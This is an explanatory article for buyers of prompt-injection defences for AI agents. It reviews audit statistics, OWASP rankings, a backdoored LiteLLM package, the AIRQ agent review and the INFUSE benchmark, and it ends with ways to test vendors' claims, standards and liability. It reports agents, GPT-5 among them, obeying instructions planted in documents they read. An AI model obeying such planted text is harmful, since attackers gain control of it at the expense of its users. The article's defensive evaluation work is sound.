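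The claim also grew stronger as people repeated it. Elad wrote that 73% of audited systems "showed exposure" to prompt injection. In Hive Security's version, they "had exploitable" vulnerabilities, which suggests that someone had shown the attacks would work.

Two clues may explain where the number came from. Obsidian Security has a sentence almost identical to Vectra's, also crediting OWASP, but it says only that prompt injection appears "consistently" in audits. Somebody may have added a number to that sentence or removed one from it. Elad and SoftwareSeni also mention laboratory tests in which several layers of defence cut the attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%. Somebody may have mistaken the 73.2% for a share of deployed systems, but this is a guess.

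The original source is unknown, and buyers should ignore the figure. None of these accounts gives the number of systems the auditors examined or explains what counted as a weakness. Even a genuine audit might not represent AI systems in general, because companies choose which systems to have audited. An auditor who made enough attempts might also find some weakness in nearly any system.

### Expert opinion and recorded incidents

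A reliable source can also give a buyer two different impressions of how serious a threat is. OWASP's August 2026 list ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language models, as its two earlier lists had. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) puts it twelfth on that measure.

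OWASP says few successful injections reach a public database because companies work hard to stop them. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely attempted them.

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), a June article about another OWASP report, has a headline that seems to contradict the incident count. Both could be right, because the June report covers agents while the August list covers all applications built on language models. The June report draws on published software flaws, vendors' warnings and accounts of breaches, which a buyer can look up.

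Help Net Security describes a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a component in many agent frameworks, that was available for three hours in March 2026. Programmers and automated systems downloaded it nearly 47,000 times, though that doesn't mean there were 47,000 victims. The details of such an attack matter to buyers choosing a product, because a filter that looks for planted instructions wouldn't have stopped a poisoned package.

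### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

In June 2026 a review called the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Tech Times reports that it rated each agent on how many ways an attacker could reach it, how much damage it could do once hijacked, and how strong its defences were. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer ranked as the riskiest.

The 11% in the article's headline is the share of agents in one quarter of a chart, reserved for those with high exposure and strong defences. An agent with little exposure would fall outside that quarter even if it were very safe. The headline says that only 11% of the agents "survive a single hostile document", which the review didn't measure. Tech Times' description of the scoring doesn't mention giving the agents such a document and counting how many obeyed it.

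Tech Times calls the review independent but doesn't say who paid for it. The three ratings could help a buyer see which agents need the tightest restrictions, but not which of two similar products is better at resisting an attack.

Nasr and colleagues' study is more useful for judging filters because they attacked the products. Some of the team worked for AI developers, but Google's researchers had no obvious reason to make Google's own Model Armor look bad, so the result for that product is more believable. Academics more often test filters they can download, and a company's paid version may behave differently.

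### What INFUSE adds

A fair test also has to measure whether the agent still does its job. Nguyen and colleagues at Vanderbilt University ran INFUSE's tasks with and without planted attacks. On average, the models completed about 63% of the tasks without attacks and 51% with them, as judged by a language model.

A test needs to measure both whether an agent completes the user's task and whether it follows the attacker's instructions. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, but it also acted on the planted text in 26.3% of them. It often treated the attacker's instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the user's work. A company that measured only task completion would have concluded that the agent was performing very well.

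A low attack success rate can mislead too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2%, but only because its runs kept reaching a spending limit and stopping early. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance to attack. The rate was 11.4% by their automatic checks.

Results also depend on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. The study's main judge was a single model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed only moderately with human reviewers (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and tended to miss successful attacks. A panel of three models from different developers scored 0.92. Buyers should ask how a vendor decided that an attack had failed, and whether people checked a sample.

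The same defence can help one model and harm another. Adding stricter instructions to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate under attack by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9 points. Rewording outside text before the agent read it made attacks less successful on average, but slightly more successful on two of the five models. A vendor's average is therefore a poor guide to how a product will work with the buyer's own model.

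The software around the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked on their simple test agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, using the same models. The attack worked again in only 102 cases (22.4%). Some of the failures may be due to chance, since an attack that works once won't always work again. The team also didn't look for attacks that fail on the simple agent but work on the commercial ones.

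INFUSE covers more routes of attack than most earlier tests, but only for agents that work by typing commands. It leaves out browsers with the user's logins, for example, and it is a static test. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, from a study of 14 models, that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time. Combining that method with INFUSE's ordinary tasks would give buyers a better test than either alone.

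### A trial that a buyer could run

A buyer can test some claims without a research team. Suppose a vendor claims that its filter blocks 99% of attacks, and the buyer tries 100 varied attacks that the vendor hasn't seen. If m is the share of attacks that the filter really misses, and the attacks are independent, the chance that two or fewer get through is

(1 − m)^100 + 100m(1 − m)^99 + 4,950m²(1 − m)^98

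A filter that really blocks 99% of attacks would pass this test about 92% of the time, compared with about 12% for one that blocks 95% and about 0.2% for one that blocks 90%. So 100 attacks are enough to expose a badly exaggerated claim, but a buyer would need more to reliably tell 99% from 95%.

Buyers should test the product with their own model and agent software, running each attack with the product switched on and then off, as Google does with its own defences. They should send attacks through every route the agent will use, and mix them with a few weeks of ordinary work to see how often the product disrupts that work. A skilled tester should then study the attacks that failed and try again.

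Vendors should publish their failures as well as their successes. Anthropic did this when it reported that a stronger attacker succeeded in most of its attempts on Opus 5. Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing test results, so each new buyer has to repeat the same tests. Buyers should look for such a clause before signing.

### Standards and certificates

Three sets of guidance can help a company to organise its defences, but none certifies that a product resists prompt injection. NIST, the US standards agency, is working on two of them. The first adapts its security controls to AI systems, and Vectra AI expected a public draft in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The second extends NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and was in preliminary draft by early February, according to AI Security Platform's *Last Week in AI Security* (2026). OWASP added the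 third in June, a framework for judging how well an organisation manages its agents.

Vendors sometimes overstate what AI standards and frameworks require. Obsidian Security says that NIST's AI risk framework and the international standard ISO 42001 "now mandate specific controls" against prompt injection, but both are voluntary. A company can get an ISO 42001 certificate, but this covers how the company manages AI and doesn't show that its agents have withstood an attack.

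The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them. Vectra AI and SoftwareSeni both give 2 August 2026 as the deadline, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so buyers should check whether it has changed. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. SoftwareSeni warns of fines of up to €35 million or 7%, but that maximum applies only to banned uses of AI.

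### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

EU data protection law requires a company to take appropriate steps to secure the personal data it handles. If its agent leaks customers' records, the company may have to tell the regulator within 72 hours, and buying a filter doesn't transfer that duty to the vendor.

It is less clear whether the agent's maker must also pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, but no attacker was involved. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or the loss of personal files, and a maker can't escape liability for a defect just because an attacker exploited it. Courts will have to decide whether an agent is defective if it obeys a planted instruction, when no developer knows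 how to prevent this completely.

Those rules don't cover a company's business losses, so its contract with the vendor matters more. Software suppliers usually limit how much they will pay. A vendor could reasonably refuse to guarantee that its product will stop 99% of future attacks, but it could agree to a test before the sale and a refund if the product fails.
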